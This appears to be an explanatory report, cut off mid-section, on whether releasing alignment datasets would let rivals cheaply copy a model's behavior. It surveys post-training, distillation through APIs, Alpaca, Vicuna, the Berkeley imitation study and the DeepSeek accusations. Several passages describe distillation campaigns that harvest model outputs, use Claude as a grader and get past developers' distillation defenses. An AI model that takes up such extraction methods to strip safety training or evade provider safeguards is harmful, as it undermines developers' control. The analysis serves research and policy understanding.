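# Would releasing alignment datasets let rivals copy a model's behavior cheaply?

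## The argument for keeping alignment data secret

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic use large collections of example answers, comparisons, rules and scores, called alignment data, to shape how assistants like ChatGPT and Claude behave. Few developers publish this data. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research laboratory, told Tech Brew (2024) that even developers who let anyone download their finished models mostly withhold the full details of this stage of training. A common explanation is that a competitor could train its own model on the published data and cheaply obtain behavior that the developer paid a great deal to produce. But competitors can already pay to query the model and collect its answers, so it is unclear how much the data would add.

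The explanation deserves a test because secrecy limits what everyone outside the company can check. Someone who wants to know why an assistant refuses one request and grants another can try out requests and read whatever rules the developer has made public, but cannot see whether the training examples match those rules. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Helen Toner (2026), who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, argued that the public should know what goals developers train their models to pursue, since choosing them involves politically loaded decisions. She said that worries about intellectual property must not become an excuse for withholding information about risks. But she also described full datasets as commercially sensitive, and opposed forcing companies to disclose what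 would damage their competitiveness.

### How developers shape a model's conduct

A developer first trains a base model, which only predicts text. When given a question, it may answer or continue with more questions, because the text it learned from contains both patterns. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, and its steps usually come in the following order.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer gathers prompts, obtains good answers to them from people or another model, and trains the base model to reproduce those answers. The developer then collects preference data. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person or another model marks the better one. The developer uses these marks to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Training pushes the preferred answer's score, r₁, above the rejected answer's score, r₂,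 by lowering the loss −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. This loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and about 0.05 when the preferred answer leads by 3 points. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This data is on-policy, meaning that the model being trained wrote the answers. Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the preference pairs.

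These stages once changed how a model behaved far more than what it knew. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the base and post-trained models did equally well on average on multiple-choice exams. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to build skill as well, especially in mathematics and programming, so a post-training dataset today may contain much that has little to do with behavior.

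Alignment data in the narrower sense comes in five main kinds. The examples below are illustrations and do not come from any real dataset.

| Kind | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers | Prompts with an answer to reproduce | A question about a withheld rental deposit, with an answer that lists the tenant's options and advises checking local law |
| Preference pairs | Two answers to one prompt, with a mark on the better | Two comments on a weak poem, one flattering and one frank, with the mark on the frank one |
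| Written principles | Rules in plain language | "Do not help anyone enter a computer system without its owner's permission" |
| Graders | Instructions or models that score answers | A scoring sheet that takes off two points when a refusal lectures the user |
| Reasoning about rules | Worked deliberation before an answer | A passage that weighs a nurse's question about drug doses against a rule on dangerous advice, and decides to answer |

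One of the five, the goals and specifications behind a model, is already partly public. Toner credited OpenAI and Anthropic with voluntarily sharing a version of theirs. The dispute over secrecy is therefore mostly about the examples, comparisons, graders and reasoning that developers use to put these principles into practice.

### Learning from a model's answers

A rival with no access to any of this can still learn from the finished product. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The rival sends prompts through the API, the paid interface to the model, stores the answers, and fine-tunes its own model on the result. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, give the standard loss for a rival who sees only the teacher's text:

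loss = −log q(y | x), averaged over all pairs of x and y

Here x is a prompt, y is the teacher's answer, and q(y | x) is the probability that the student assigns to that answer. A language model writes in small pieces called tokens, so the logarithm is a sum with one term per token. If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 0.01, that token adds 4.6 to the loss; at a probability of 0.9, it adds only 0.1. Training adjusts the student to reduce the loss, which makes it more likely to answer as the teacher did.

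Supervised fine-tuning on the developer's own data uses the same formula, but the prompts x and answers y come from a different source. In the developer's dataset, someone wrote or chose each y before training was complete. Through the API, y comes from the fully trained model and already reflects the preference data, the graders and the reinforcement learning, so the API may be the better source of answers. The dataset is the better source of prompts because it includes the borderline requests and traps that the developer's staff learned to worry about, often after something went wrong. Without it, a rival has to think of these for itself. The dataset may also hold material that never reaches a user, such as rejected answers and the instructions given to graders.

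That extra material matters because plain imitation has known weaknesses, and Chen and colleagues describe two. The student model is trained only on good answers, so it never learns what to avoid. It is also trained to continue the teacher's text, but in use it must continue its own, so an early mistake leads to more. Comparisons and scores on the student's own answers help with both problems.

### The case for secrecy

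The strongest version of the argument starts with the expense of producing alignment data, which takes staff time, paid annotators and failed attempts. Hannaneh Hajishirzi of Ai2 told Tech Brew in 2024 that the big companies had worked out post-training but the open-source community had not, because of the effort involved. If a developer published its data, anyone with a base model and enough computing power for a training run could use the product of that effort.

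Releasing the data would also give rivals things they can't get from the model's answers alone. The clearest example is the developer's grader. A rival limited to the API can learn only from the answers it collects, but with the grader it could score any number of answers from its own model, and so run reinforcement learning toward the developer's standard for as long as it could pay for the compute. Reasoning about rules is another example, since users see a refusal but not the considerations that led to it. There is some evidence that hidden text of this sort helps a student model. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports an OpenAI test in which students that learned from exact reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working out an answer, outperformed students that learned from high-level summaries. The tasks were coding and defensive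 security, so the test does not settle whether reasoning about conduct has the same advantage over a summary.

A developer can also control access to its API by charging for it, watching for suspicious patterns, closing accounts, and invoking terms of service that forbid training competing models, but it cannot recall a dataset it has published. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that the company's new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. If defenses of this kind hold, the API becomes a much poorer substitute for the dataset, and a developer that published its data would be giving away what those defenses protect.

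### The reply that the API is enough

However, anyone who can use the model can already collect most of what secrecy is meant to protect. Nathan Lambert, who works on post-training at Ai2, writes in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that a stronger model's outputs can serve as answers to instructions, as preference data, and as checks on answers during reinforcement learning. Those are close substitutes for three of the five kinds of alignment data. The think tank CNAS (2026) points out that a developer can also target specific skills by choosing what to ask and how often. Presumably a rival can target conduct in the same way, for example by sending the model ten thousand medical questions to collect examples of how it declines them.

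Rivals can also build preference data this way without human annotators, even though the API returns answers and not comparisons. Chen and colleagues took the teacher's answer to each prompt as the preferred one and the untrained student's own answer as the rejected one, on the assumption that a small model's answer is almost always worse. With GPT-5-Chat as the teacher and four students of 3 to 14 billion parameters, the method matched or beat the best existing techniques in 15 of 16 comparisons. It also trained ten times faster than its main competitor, an adversarial method. Rivals can use the teacher as a grader too. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), a report on campaigns by three Chinese laboratories, describes one laboratory having Claude score answers against a rubric, in effect using it as a reward model.

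Even hidden reasoning may be less of an obstacle to copying than it looks. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) showed that data easily obtained from current APIs can improve a student's reasoning as much as the full hidden traces do, provided the copier adds reinforcement learning afterwards. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's finding that exact traces work better than summaries. The amount of later training may explain part of the difference, since O'Shei describes the reinforcement learning in OpenAI's test as lightweight.

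The reply's weak point is that these experiments tested only reasoning or the general quality of answers. A student can improve at both without learning to refuse, admit errors or resist pressure as its teacher does. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by several leading developers, warned in its February 2026 brief *Adversarial Distillation* that copies keep strong coding ability but learn little, if any, of the teacher's safety training. If so, rivals can use the API to copy a model's skills cheaply but not much of its conduct, and alignment data would fill that gap. Developers who hold this view have a better argument for secrecy than they have so far made, though a rival willing to do without the safety training might not bother to download the data.

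Secrecy is also less complete than the argument assumes. Toner told the senators that sensitive information inside a company is already exposed to espionage, and that hackers had just taken four terabytes of data from Mercor, a major supplier of training data to American AI companies. She also distinguished publication from disclosure to the government or to an outside auditor, who could examine sensitive material inside the company under a non-disclosure agreement. The risk of copying is a much weaker reason to keep data from auditors than from rivals.

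### What developers have said

Developers have often cited competition as a reason for withholding information, and they have often complained of distillation. They have rarely joined the two.

The best-known statement of this argument, now mainly of historical interest, came with the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI declined to describe the model's size, hardware, dataset construction or training method, "given both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. That sentence covers all of GPT-4's data, for both the base model and post-training, and does not mention copying. "Competitive landscape" could equally refer to rivals learning OpenAI's methods. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), quoted the same sentence to justify a score of zero for disclosure of how much data went into the model.

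In September 2024 OpenAI made a narrower decision, to show users only a summary of the long reasoning its o1 model produced before answering. *Learning to reason with LLMs* cited user experience, "competitive advantage" and the wish to monitor the model's unaltered thoughts. It added that OpenAI did not want to show users reasoning that the company had not trained to follow its policies. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the programmer Simon Willison plausibly interpreted the commercial reason as a wish to prevent distillation, in which other models would train on the reasoning work OpenAI had invested in.

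Google gave a different explanation for a similar step in 2025, when it replaced Gemini's visible reasoning with summaries. The product manager Logan Kilpatrick said afterward that very few users of the Gemini app read the reasoning, according to VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*. In *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum, the company replied that it could explore restoring the raw reasoning for developers.

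By 2026, AI companies were writing much more directly about copying. Anthropic wrote in February that distillation lets competitors acquire capabilities "in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost" of independent development. In September, OpenAI wrote in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that extracted reasoning can reveal information withheld from the final answer and help others reproduce the model's capabilities. In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* presented the practice as a safety problem and stressed protecting exact reasoning traces. These statements concern what leaks through a product on sale. Their remedies are account checks, detection and the protection of hidden reasoning, and they do not discuss whether to publish a training set.

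No developer appears to have said publicly that it withholds alignment data to prevent distillation. Other people have made that connection, and they are guessing at motives. *Extracting alignment data in open models* calls such data a developer's "secret recipe and a massive competitive advantage". The forum post *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that laboratories may hold back safety research that would give competitors a free boost in capability. The inference is reasonable, since a company that guards its reasoning traces would probably guard its graders too. But there are other plausible reasons for secrecy. A dataset may contain users' private messages, text that a supplier licensed for internal use only, or examples that would embarrass the company. If those are the real reasons, showing that copying is a small danger would not persuade developers to publish.

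### What would have to be true

Whoever holds it, the argument that release would let rivals copy a model's behavior cheaply depends on three conditions:

1. The data carries the behavior over to a different base model.
2. The data adds something that the API does not supply as cheaply.
3. Rivals want the behavior.

A model's behavior may not transfer fully through its alignment data. A developer collects that data around its own model's mistakes, and a rival's model makes different ones. Chen and colleagues argue that rejected answers should come from the model being trained, because answers from elsewhere may correct faults that model would never commit. Published preference pairs contain the faults of the developer's model, so they might work less well on a rival's. Graders and written principles should transfer better, since a rival can apply them to whatever its own model writes.

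It is also uncertain whether rivals want to copy a model's conduct. The Frontier Model Forum lists the usual targets of unauthorized distillation as mathematical and scientific reasoning, coding and tool use, image interpretation, and general reasoning, but not conduct. Still, a company that sells an assistant to banks or hospitals needs it to be reliable and even-tempered, and might want to copy those qualities from a developer that had already paid to produce them.

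The remaining condition, that the data adds something, needs a measure. Let B stand for closeness to the developer's model, for instance the share of test prompts on which the student behaves as the teacher does. Give the rival a fixed budget for queries, computing and staff, and let each B be the best result it can reach with that money. Then

added value of release = B(API + data) − B(API)

Suppose a rival with a million dollars and API access can match the teacher on 80% of the test prompts, and on 84% with the same budget and the published data. Releasing the data then adds 4 percentage points. Suppose also that the data alone, without any queries, would have brought the rival to 75%. That would be good evidence that the data is useful, but it wouldn't measure the damage done by releasing it, because the rival could have reached 80% without it.

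The figure depends on the rival's budget, since free data may help a startup that can afford few queries a lot but a large laboratory hardly at all. It also depends on how well the developer guards its API, because a defense that stops most harvesting lowers B(API) and makes the same dataset worth more. Finally, it depends on what B measures, since a dataset can make a student's refusals more like its teacher's without bringing the student any closer in programming.

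Only the developer can run the full comparison while the data stays secret, but anyone with an account and a base model can measure the second term, B(API). University groups began to explore it in 2023, when they tried to imitate OpenAI's models using only the models' answers.

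## Alpaca and Vicuna: imitating ChatGPT from its outputs

Early in 2023 Meta gave researchers access to Llama, a family of base models, and copies soon leaked online. University groups now had a strong base model, but not the data OpenAI had used to turn its own base models into assistants. Several groups instead trained Llama on answers that OpenAI's models had written. Wolfe's *Imitation Models and the Open-Source LLM Revolution* describes how quickly researchers came to believe that anyone could reproduce the commercial models cheaply. The models from that spring are long obsolete, but the projects are still the clearest test of what a rival can get from a model's answers alone.

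### Alpaca

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford released *Alpaca* in March 2023. They started with 175 instructions and answers that people had written for Self-Instruct, an earlier academic project. They gave these as examples to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model closely related to ChatGPT, and had it write new, similar instructions and answer them. This produced about 52,000 different instructions with answers, for less than $500 in API fees. The team then used these pairs to fine-tune the smallest Llama model, which has 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Training took three hours on eight A100 graphics processors and cost less than $100.

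Five students on the team compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003, the model it was trained to imitate, without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. The researchers wrote that this result surprised them, but it was weak evidence that the models were equally good. The judges had built Alpaca, and they made fewer than 200 comparisons. The questions were also about everyday things like emails and social media posts, where a fluent answer is usually a good one.

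The team acknowledged that Alpaca often made things up. For example, it gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which moved its capital to Dodoma in 1974. Its answers were also shorter than ChatGPT's, because text-davinci-003 wrote short answers. The team put a demonstration online but later took it down, citing hosting costs and inadequate content filters, and said it had mostly served its purpose. The team also barred commercial use of Alpaca, partly because OpenAI's terms forbade using its models to develop competitors.

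Taori and colleagues published all 52,000 examples. They reasoned that the recipe was so simple that, once people knew it, releasing the data would add very little risk. The risk of releasing alignment data also depends on how much it gives rivals beyond what they could already produce. A rival who downloaded Alpaca's examples saved less than $500 and some programming. But Alpaca is about the weakest case for secrecy, since anyone could produce similar data by running a script. A developer's own examples may record years of staff decisions that no script would reproduce.

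### Vicuna and the 90% figure

Vicuna appeared at the end of the same month, from a team at Berkeley and four other universities. According to the announcement, LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the team collected about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their chats with ChatGPT, so it did not need to query OpenAI's models. The team filtered out poor samples, cut long conversations into pieces, and trained the 13-billion-parameter Llama to reproduce ChatGPT's replies. Training took a day on eight A100s. Renting spare computing capacity at a discount cut the cost from around $1,000 to around $300.

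The Vicuna team thought the questions used to test Alpaca were too easy to separate good chatbots, so it had GPT-4 write harder ones, ten in each of eight categories. GPT-4 then read Vicuna's answer to each question alongside another chatbot's and marked both out of 10. Over the 80 questions, Vicuna scored 638 points, 92% of ChatGPT's 693. In its announcement, the team rounded this to "more than 90%" of ChatGPT's quality and called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" in a footnote.

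The footnote was fair, because even Llama with no assistant training scored 513 points when GPT-4 compared it with Vicuna, which is 74% of what ChatGPT scored in its own comparison. If a base model can get 74%, Vicuna's 92% is further from perfection than it looks. Vicuna's total also depended on which model it was compared with, rising from 638 against ChatGPT to 704 against Alpaca. A more informative result from the same test is that GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer as good as or better than ChatGPT's on 45% of the questions.

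Neither the Stanford team nor LMSYS had OpenAI's reward model, its instructions to annotators or any of its training data, including preference pairs, so whatever their models shared with ChatGPT came from Llama and from the answers they were trained on. LMSYS did have prompts from real ChatGPT users, which reflect what people ask better than model-written instructions do, but these prompts probably include few of the borderline requests that make a developer's own prompts valuable.

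### GPT-4 as a judge

The method's biggest weakness was its judge, GPT-4. A few months later, several of Vicuna's creators tested GPT-4 as a judge in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). They gave it pairs of similar answers and then swapped their order. Its verdict stayed the same in only 65% of cases, and in another 30% it picked whichever answer came first. On ten math questions, each presented in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. Giving it a reference solution cut the failures to three.

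GPT-4 agreed with human experts, mostly graduate students, in 85% of the comparisons where neither side declared a tie. The experts agreed with one another in 81%. GPT-4 was therefore a reasonable substitute for a human rater, but human raters are not always careful about facts either. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found systematic biases in AI judges that can still distort rankings of models, including a length bias that varies from one model family to another.

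Zheng and colleagues also compared the models on MT-bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations that GPT-4 marks out of 10, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions with fixed answers. GPT-3.5 was the model behind ChatGPT when Vicuna appeared.

| Model | MT-bench (out of 10) | MMLU (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 13B, untrained | 2.61 | 47.0 |
| Alpaca 13B | 4.53 | 48.1 |
| Vicuna 13B | 6.39 | 52.1 |
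| GPT-3.5 | 7.94 | 70.0 |

How closely Vicuna copied ChatGPT depends mostly on the measure. Training on ChatGPT's conversations closed 71% of the gap between Llama and GPT-3.5 on MT-bench, but only 22% of the gap on MMLU. Results also varied by subject within MT-bench. In the humanities, Vicuna won 47.5% of its comparisons with other models and GPT-3.5 won 53.8%, while in mathematics Vicuna won 18.0% and GPT-3.5 won 63.8%.

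### The Berkeley study

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues examined this discrepancy more thoroughly in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). Several of them had recently built their own imitation model, Koala, so they were not hostile to imitation. The conference version, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (2024), added tests of summarization and school mathematics and softened the conclusion.

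The team trained a series of models, varying the base model and the amount of imitation data. The base models ranged from GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, to Llama, with 7 and 13 billion, and the data ranged from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. Most of the data came from ChatGPT answers that were already public, which the team collected without sending OpenAI any queries. This collection contained about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a research corpus that compares ChatGPT with human experts, and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on public chat servers.

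About 70 crowd workers then compared ChatGPT's answers with those of imitation models on 255 new prompts. For each pair, they chose the better answer or called a tie, without knowing which model wrote which. They rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends but favored ChatGPT slightly more. The crowd ratings cost roughly $5,000, more than eight times Alpaca's budget, which helps explain why projects with less money evaluated their own models or used GPT-4 to do it.

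The team also tested the models on MMLU, on a programming test, on mathematics word problems, and on Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions. But the models trained on the broad collection did no better than the original Llama on any of these benchmarks, and sometimes did worse. Adding more of the same data did not help.

Imitating a single task worked much better. For factual questions, the researchers picked ten examples from Natural Questions itself and had ChatGPT write about 6,000 similar questions with answers. For summarization, they collected ChatGPT's summaries of 200,000 passages. The table shows the results for the 13-billion-parameter Llama. The summarization score measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary.

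| Training | Natural Questions (% correct) | News summarization |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 27.3 |
| Broad collection of ChatGPT answers | 15 | 30.7 |
| ChatGPT answers for this one task | 27 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT itself | 31 | 39.9 |

Training on 6,000 targeted examples closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between the student, Llama, and ChatGPT on factual questions. Training on more than ten times as many general examples instead lowered the student's score by 5 points. A rival who wants one particular ability can therefore get much of it with a modest number of well-chosen queries, but copying all of a model's abilities would require queries that cover all of them.

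Conduct might be either a narrow task or a broad one. How an assistant answers questions about medicines looks like a single task, and a rival could probably copy it by asking enough of those questions. How it behaves across all the situations it may meet is as broad as a task can be. The Berkeley team did not run the targeted experiment on conduct, so the comparison only suggests that a developer's own prompts would be most useful to a rival copying this broader behavior.

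### Why style transferred and facts did not

The crowd workers were responding to a real similarity in style between the imitation models and ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, Llama did the same 13% of the time before imitation training and 81% of the time after 150 million tokens of imitation data. When Gudibande and colleagues asked ChatGPT the same questions again, it matched its own use of lists only 83% of the time, so the imitation model had almost no room left to improve on this measure. Tone transferred even faster. GPT-4 classed 57% of Llama's answers as authoritative in tone before imitation training and 99% after the first 20 million tokens.

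One of the team's examples, a technical question comparing two reinforcement learning methods, shows the danger. ChatGPT and the imitation model both answered with an introductory paragraph, a list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's content was mostly correct and the imitation model's was wrong throughout. A crowd worker who did not know the subject would have had little reason to prefer one answer to the other.

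The way fine-tuning works explains most of this. In a set of fifty thousand conversations, nearly every answer the student learns to reproduce has the teacher's layout and tone, while any particular fact may appear once or never. A base model gets its facts from its original training on more than a thousand times as much text, and a little extra training on conversations hardly changes them.

Training a student model on facts it didn't learn in its original training may even do harm. The Berkeley team credits this argument to OpenAI's John Schulman and others. Suppose ChatGPT gives the year of an obscure treaty that never appeared in Llama's original training data. Llama can't work out the year, but it can still learn to answer questions about treaties with a definite year, whether or not it has learned the right one.

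This explanation also accounts for the success of the 6,000 targeted examples, which at first seems to contradict it. The training questions were different from the test questions, so they could have supplied few of the answers directly. They probably taught Llama to retrieve what it already knew and state it in two or three words, which matters because Natural Questions gives credit only for an exact match. For the same reason, the fall from 20% to 15% after broad training need not mean that Llama forgot anything. The researchers suspected a mismatch between the conversational training data and the short answers the test requires. They have good evidence that imitation adds little knowledge, but much weaker evidence that it destroys knowledge.

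### More data or a better base model

Changing the base model improved results far more than adding data did. As the team moved from the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 to the 13-billion-parameter Llama, scores rose on every benchmark, and so did ratings from crowd workers and GPT-4. The comparison is a little rough because the models also differ in training text and design, but the reason one base model is better hardly matters to a rival deciding where to spend money.

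The finding that more data does not help was too strong even in 2023. Zheng and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama on 3,000 selected conversations, and then on a full set with 77 times as many tokens. The MT-bench score GPT-4 gave the model barely moved, from 5.95 to 6.00, as the Berkeley result predicts. But its MMLU score rose from 37.3% to 47.1%, about the level of a Llama almost twice its size without this training. The results may differ because the full set had 370 million tokens, more than double the Berkeley maximum, or because the teams trained their models differently. Either way, a student that can learn to sound like ChatGPT from very few conversations can also gain knowledge, or at least get better at using what it has, from a large enough set.

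In the first version of their paper, Gudibande and colleagues called imitation "a false promise" and said that closing the gap would take either an unwieldy amount of data or a better base model. In the conference version, they said that imitation is useful for teaching a model to follow instructions and avoid toxic language, but falls short in other ways. Both versions list reasons for caution. The team used only supervised fine-tuning, but a copier could also use the teacher to score answers in reinforcement learning. The team also collected its data by simple means, and more cleverly chosen queries might work better.

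Both versions also conclude that if two groups have equally good base models, "one can easily mimic the persona and behavior of the other model" without paying for expensive fine-tuning data. This conclusion attracted less notice than the title. The researchers therefore thought a company was safest if its advantage lay in its base model, and more exposed if it took someone else's base model and relied on its own private fine-tuning data. On this view, keeping fine-tuning data secret protects a company less than it might hope.

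### Orca and the models distilled from R1

*Orca*, published by Mukherjee, Mitra and colleagues at Microsoft in June 2023, less than two weeks after the Berkeley study, tested whether the limits lay in imitation itself or in the answers being imitated. The researchers used the same 13-billion-parameter Llama as Vicuna, but collected about five million answers from ChatGPT and another million from GPT-4, and instructed both models to explain their reasoning. Orca more than doubled Vicuna's score on difficult reasoning problems and roughly matched ChatGPT's, though it still trailed GPT-4. Since the base model had not changed, the improvement had to come from the answers, which were far more numerous and showed how the teacher had reached its conclusions.

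The Chinese company DeepSeek took this much further in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to write out long chains of reasoning before it answers. The company then fine-tuned six open models from the Qwen and Llama families on about 800,000 examples made with R1, most of which included reasoning. It did not use reinforcement learning on these six models, although it expected that doing so would improve them further.

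R1's examples averaged 5,355 tokens each, compared with about 85 for Alpaca's in 2023. They totaled about 4.3 billion tokens, nearly 29 times the most that the Berkeley team had used. For each reasoning problem, DeepSeek also sampled several solutions, kept only the correct ones, and threw out those that were hard to read.

The table shows the share of problems each model solved in a single attempt. AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students, GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench is a programming test. Newer models have since beaten all these scores.

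| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Llama 8B, distilled | 50.4% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Llama 70B, distilled | 70.0% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
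| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

These are gains in accuracy rather than style, because answers on these tests are either right or wrong, whatever their tone. DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model without a teacher, using more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. That model solved 47.0% of the AIME problems, compared with 72.6% for the student trained on R1's examples. Guo and colleagues concluded that a small model improves more by learning from a strong teacher than through its own reinforcement learning, and with much less compute.

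DeepSeek trained the distilled models on the same 800,000 examples it had assembled for R1's own supervised fine-tuning. The distilled models were therefore in roughly the position of a rival who had obtained a developer's post-training dataset, and they benefited greatly from it. But about three quarters of the data was mathematics and programming, and only 22% was general material such as writing, factual questions and role-play. The scores for the distilled models also cover only reasoning. The experiment is therefore good evidence about the value of skill data but almost none about the value of alignment data in the narrower sense.

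The experiment also doesn't measure how much releasing the dataset would add. DeepSeek had made R1 itself public, so an outsider could have collected similar reasoning by running the model on their own problems. They would have needed several hundred thousand good problems and a way to check the solutions. The experiment did not compare a student model trained on such a collection with one trained on DeepSeek's.

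### What survives of the 2023 finding

Imitation can transfer a great deal of ability if the student model trains on enough of the teacher's answers and those answers include the teacher's reasoning. The broad claim that imitation transfers only style is therefore wrong. The Berkeley team had partly allowed for this when it wrote that matching ChatGPT might take far larger, more varied and better datasets. It thought such datasets were a long way off, but DeepSeek built one within two years.

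The explanation behind the claim has held up better. A worked solution shows how the teacher model breaks a problem into steps, checks a result and goes back when something is wrong. These habits recur across examples, as ChatGPT's lists and summaries did, so fine-tuning can teach them in the same way. They are useful only if the student model already has the relevant knowledge. Guo and colleagues think that base models do contain much of what hard reasoning requires, and that later training brings it out. The Berkeley team took a similar view of fine-tuning in 2023.

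The base model also limits how well the copy performs. The smallest R1 student easily beat GPT-4o at competition mathematics but fell well short of it on graduate-level science, where guessing among four options would score 25%. Larger Qwen students did better on every test. However, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen almost equaled the 70-billion-parameter Llama at AIME, presumably because of what each had learned before DeepSeek trained it. A rival with a poor base model would get much less from the same examples, whether it bought them through an API or downloaded them.

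The 2023 experiments are still more informative about behavior than the later ones, which hardly measured it. They showed that a student can pick up most of its teacher's manner from a few thousand conversations, which cost little or nothing to collect. The Berkeley team expected copying to be easy if the base models were equally good, and rivals are now closer to meeting that condition because they start from much better base models than Llama was. A released dataset would add very little to what a rival can already get in tone, format and willingness to follow instructions. That judgment rests on simple measures, though, such as list-making, length and tone, and a score for toxic language. An assistant's conduct also includes knowing when to refuse, admitting ignorance and holding to a correct answer under pressure, and imitation in 2023 plainly did not teach students to admit ignorance.

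## The dispute over DeepSeek and OpenAI's models

OpenAI and several US government bodies have accused DeepSeek of copying from OpenAI. DeepSeek denies that R1 learned by copying OpenAI's examples, and neither side has published the records that would settle the matter. The university groups that imitated ChatGPT in 2023, by contrast, said openly whose answers they had trained on.

### The accusations of early 2025

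DeepSeek's R1 caused alarm because it seemed to match OpenAI's o1 at a reported training cost of about $6 million. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) says that as early as 2024, Microsoft's security researchers had noticed people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. Shortly after R1 appeared, OpenAI and Microsoft began investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained that data without permission, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times. David Sacks, the White House's lead adviser on AI, told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

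None of them published that evidence. Heavy API use may not be evidence of copying, since companies also query rivals' models to test their own. For instance, *DeepSeek-R1* reports scores on a benchmark that uses a GPT-4 model as the judge. But testing takes far fewer queries than training, so it would not easily explain a large volume of queries.

In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded that it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation to create R1. A year later, Mahmood (2026) presented *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* as testimony to the same committee for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group. Mahmood pointed out that V3, the DeepSeek assistant that shares R1's base model, often identified itself as ChatGPT, and treated this as a sign of how much DeepSeek had distilled.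 This is weak evidence, because people had posted many ChatGPT conversations on the web by 2024, and a model could learn from them to call itself ChatGPT without its developer ever querying OpenAI's models.

### DeepSeek's answer

DeepSeek gives much the same explanation. According to an appendix to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company trained V3's base model only on web pages and e-books and added no synthetic text. It acknowledges that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have gained knowledge from them indirectly. It denies deliberately adding such answers during the "cooldown", the last part of base training.

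DeepSeek went further during peer review of the paper, which Nature published in September 2025. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called this rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, could not be completely sure that DeepSeek had used no OpenAI examples, but thought other laboratories' attempts to replicate R1 showed that DeepSeek's method was probably good enough without them.

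These denials cover the base model's data and the reasoning examples, but they reveal less about the data that shaped R1's behavior. Most of R1's fine-tuning examples were reasoning problems that an earlier version of R1 had solved. The rest were general examples, including some about how the model describes itself, and came partly from V3's fine-tuning data. According to DeepSeek's technical report on V3, an older DeepSeek model wrote the answers for such examples and people checked them, so the same question applies to the older model's training data. DeepSeek also licenses datasets from outside suppliers, according to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*. A supplier could have used OpenAI's models without telling DeepSeek, though there is no evidence that one did.

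### How far reinforcement learning explains R1

DeepSeek's best evidence is an experimental model called R1-Zero, which Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, trained from V3's base model without any example answers. R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each problem, and a program checked them. For a mathematics problem, a correct final answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned 0. Leaving aside a second reward for correct formatting, training then weighted each answer by its advantage:

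advantage = (answer's reward − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

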